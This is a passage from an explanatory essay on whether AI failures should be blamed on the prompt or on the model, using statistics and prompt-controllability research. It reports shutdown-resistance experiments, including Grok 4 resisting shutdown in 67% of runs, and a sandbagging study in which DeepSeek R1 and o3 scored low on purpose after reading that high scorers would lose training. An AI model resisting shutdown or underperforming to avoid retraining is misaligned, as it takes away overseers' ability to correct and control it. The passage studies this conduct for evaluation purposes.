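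Thorstad thinks the results offer little support for fears that a future system could resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, because the task involved no serious harm, it was a single study, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and further clarification removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests. Someone can accept all of this and still think Grok 4's 67% resistance rate is a fault in Grok 4. In Hou and colleagues' terms, a model that resists 67% of the time after a clarification still has 0.91 bits of entropy within it.

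### What did the clearer prompt change?

Gerson and Aditya applied their rule to a case of sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. Each model took an arithmetic test after reading a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its training removed. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%.

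R1's reasoning suggested that it scored low because it misread the researchers' intent, although the behavior looks like self-preservation. The instructions said that the researchers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. R1 combined this with the rule about high scores and often concluded that they wanted it to score low. After the researchers clarified their intent in the text, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about intent fully explained the behavior.

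But their revisions did more than clarify intent. One version deleted the sentence about deployment, made the document longer, and marked the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore. The other moved that passage into a list of past changes. A model that wanted to avoid retraining might also have scored higher after these edits, because it would have paid less attention to the threat. Leaving the passage where it was and adding "Please answer as many questions correctly as you can" would have been a better test of the confusion theory.

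*Why did my model do that?*, a companion investigation, expresses less confidence about o3 than about R1 because the researchers couldn't see o3's full reasoning. It calls changing the prompt by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it is hard to tell what such a change alters. A rewrite can settle an ambiguity, supply a missing fact, repeat an instruction the model had not followed, or give away the answer, and only the first shows that the old prompt was ambiguous.

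### When no prompt seems to work

Blaming the model because no rewrite helped is risky, since nobody can try every prompt. With Grok 4, clarifying the plain instruction reduced resistance only from 72% to 67%. An engineer who stopped there might well have concluded that wording made no difference, but the next wording reduced resistance to 2%.

Failed prompts support a general conclusion only if they are a random sample from some larger group. In that case the same rule of thumb applies, and after sixty failures up to about 5% of the group could still work. But an engineer's sixty attempts are usually variations on the first few ideas, so they are weak evidence about prompts that nobody on the team would think of.

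Trying many prompts can also produce a false success. Suppose the company tries 30 prompts on model A, running each five times, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 40%. Each has an 8% chance of five clean runs, so there is a 91% chance that at least one will appear to have fixed the problem. The company should run the successful prompt many more times before it blames the old wording.

Searching more widely for a prompt that works doesn't help either, because with no limits on what the prompt can say, some prompt nearly always works. The company could put "Reply with '30 days'" in the prompt, and almost any model would give the right answer.

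Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system to a desired state. They call an output reachable from a given text if some added prompt makes the model produce it. Their measure of control, for a collection of texts and target outputs, is

probability that the target is not reachable with at most k added tokens ≤ ε

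They took passages from Wikipedia and searched automatically for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The token that really came next was reachable at least 97% of the time, so ε is 3% for k = 10. The 75 tokens that the model had originally rated most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four or fewer added tokens turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

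These results cover a single next token, not a whole answer, and the search allowed meaningless strings that no user would write. They also undermine the idea that reaching the right answer shows the model knew it. If short prompts can produce most of 75 different continuations, nearly all of which are wrong for a question with one correct answer, then finding a prompt that produces the correct one is weak evidence of knowledge. (Asking the question plainly, with no steering, is a better check.)

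The mathematical result in the paper supports the opposite conclusion but is much narrower. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on what a single attention head can output when someone controls only part of its input. The limit depends on the singular values of the head's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix can stretch its input. A language model combines many heads with other components, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular answer is impossible for a whole model.

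*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves something more sweeping. A Transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and a computable function is anything that a computer program could work out given unlimited time and memory. The theorem has three parts, and their order matters:

there is one Transformer of finite size such that, for every computable function, there is a prompt that makes this Transformer compute it

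According to the theorem, there is a Transformer that can perform any computable task with its weights fixed, using the prompt as its program. The right prompt would remove any failure on such a task, so anyone who blames the prompt whenever a better one exists would have to blame it every time. But the theorem doesn't establish that GPT-5 or model A has this property, and a proof that a prompt exists doesn't mean that anyone could find or write it.

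Likewise, for any prompt and any correct answer, some set of weights would produce that answer. Someone could, for example, build a network that outputs "30 days" for every input. So if there are no restrictions on the prompt or the weights, almost every failure could be fixed by changing either one, and this doesn't help us decide which to blame.

### Which prompts should a model handle?

To decide whether the prompt or the model is at fault, we therefore have to state which prompts are reasonable, meaning those a model ought to succeed with, and what failure rate is acceptable. If a reasonable prompt fails more often than that, the model is at fault, even if another wording would have worked. If the failing prompt isn't reasonable and the reasonable ones work, the prompt is at fault. If the reasonable ones also fail too often, both the prompt and the model need fixing.

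Suppose the company accepts up to 15 failures per 100, and model A exceeds that limit with P but not with Q. If customers write prompts like P and the company has promised to support them, A is at fault and the company should consider model B, which stays within the limit with both prompts. If only trained staff use the system, and their manual tells them to write prompts like Q, whoever wrote P is at fault. The failure rates are the same in both cases, but the fault differs because the company has promised its users different things.

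The class of reasonable prompts can be too narrow or too broad. If reasonable prompts had to pass Anh-Hoang and colleagues' checklist for specific prompts, the user would be at fault for almost every failure on an ordinary question. If any string of tokens counted as reasonable, the model would be at fault for failing on garbled text like prompt R.

The company should choose the class of prompts before it looks at the results, and should leave out prompts that contain the answer. It should also account for hindsight. DeepMind's team wrote its explanation of how to comply after seeing how Gemini had gone wrong, and someone deploying the model for the first time wouldn't have known to include it. Once a developer has published that advice, it is more reasonable to expect people to follow it.

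In the shutdown experiments, the disagreement is about how much a reasonable instruction has to say. If it only has to say that the model should allow shutdown before finishing its task, Grok 4 does badly, with a failure rate of 67%, while o3 and GPT-5 already do well with a less explicit instruction. If it has to put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4's failure rate is 2%. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what the model controls. It might be fine for a program that solves practice problems but far too high for one that runs industrial equipment.

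If a class of prompts is too large to list, the company can test a sample. It could ask 60 customers to write their own version of a request, without showing them the failure, and run each version enough times to see whether it stays within the limit of 15 failures per 100. If 45 of the 60 versions do, then an estimated 75% of versions written by customers like these would stay within the limit, with a 95% interval of 63% to 84%. The company can then report that model A exceeds the limit on about a quarter of the prompts its customers write. Another team could check this by collecting 60 more prompts.
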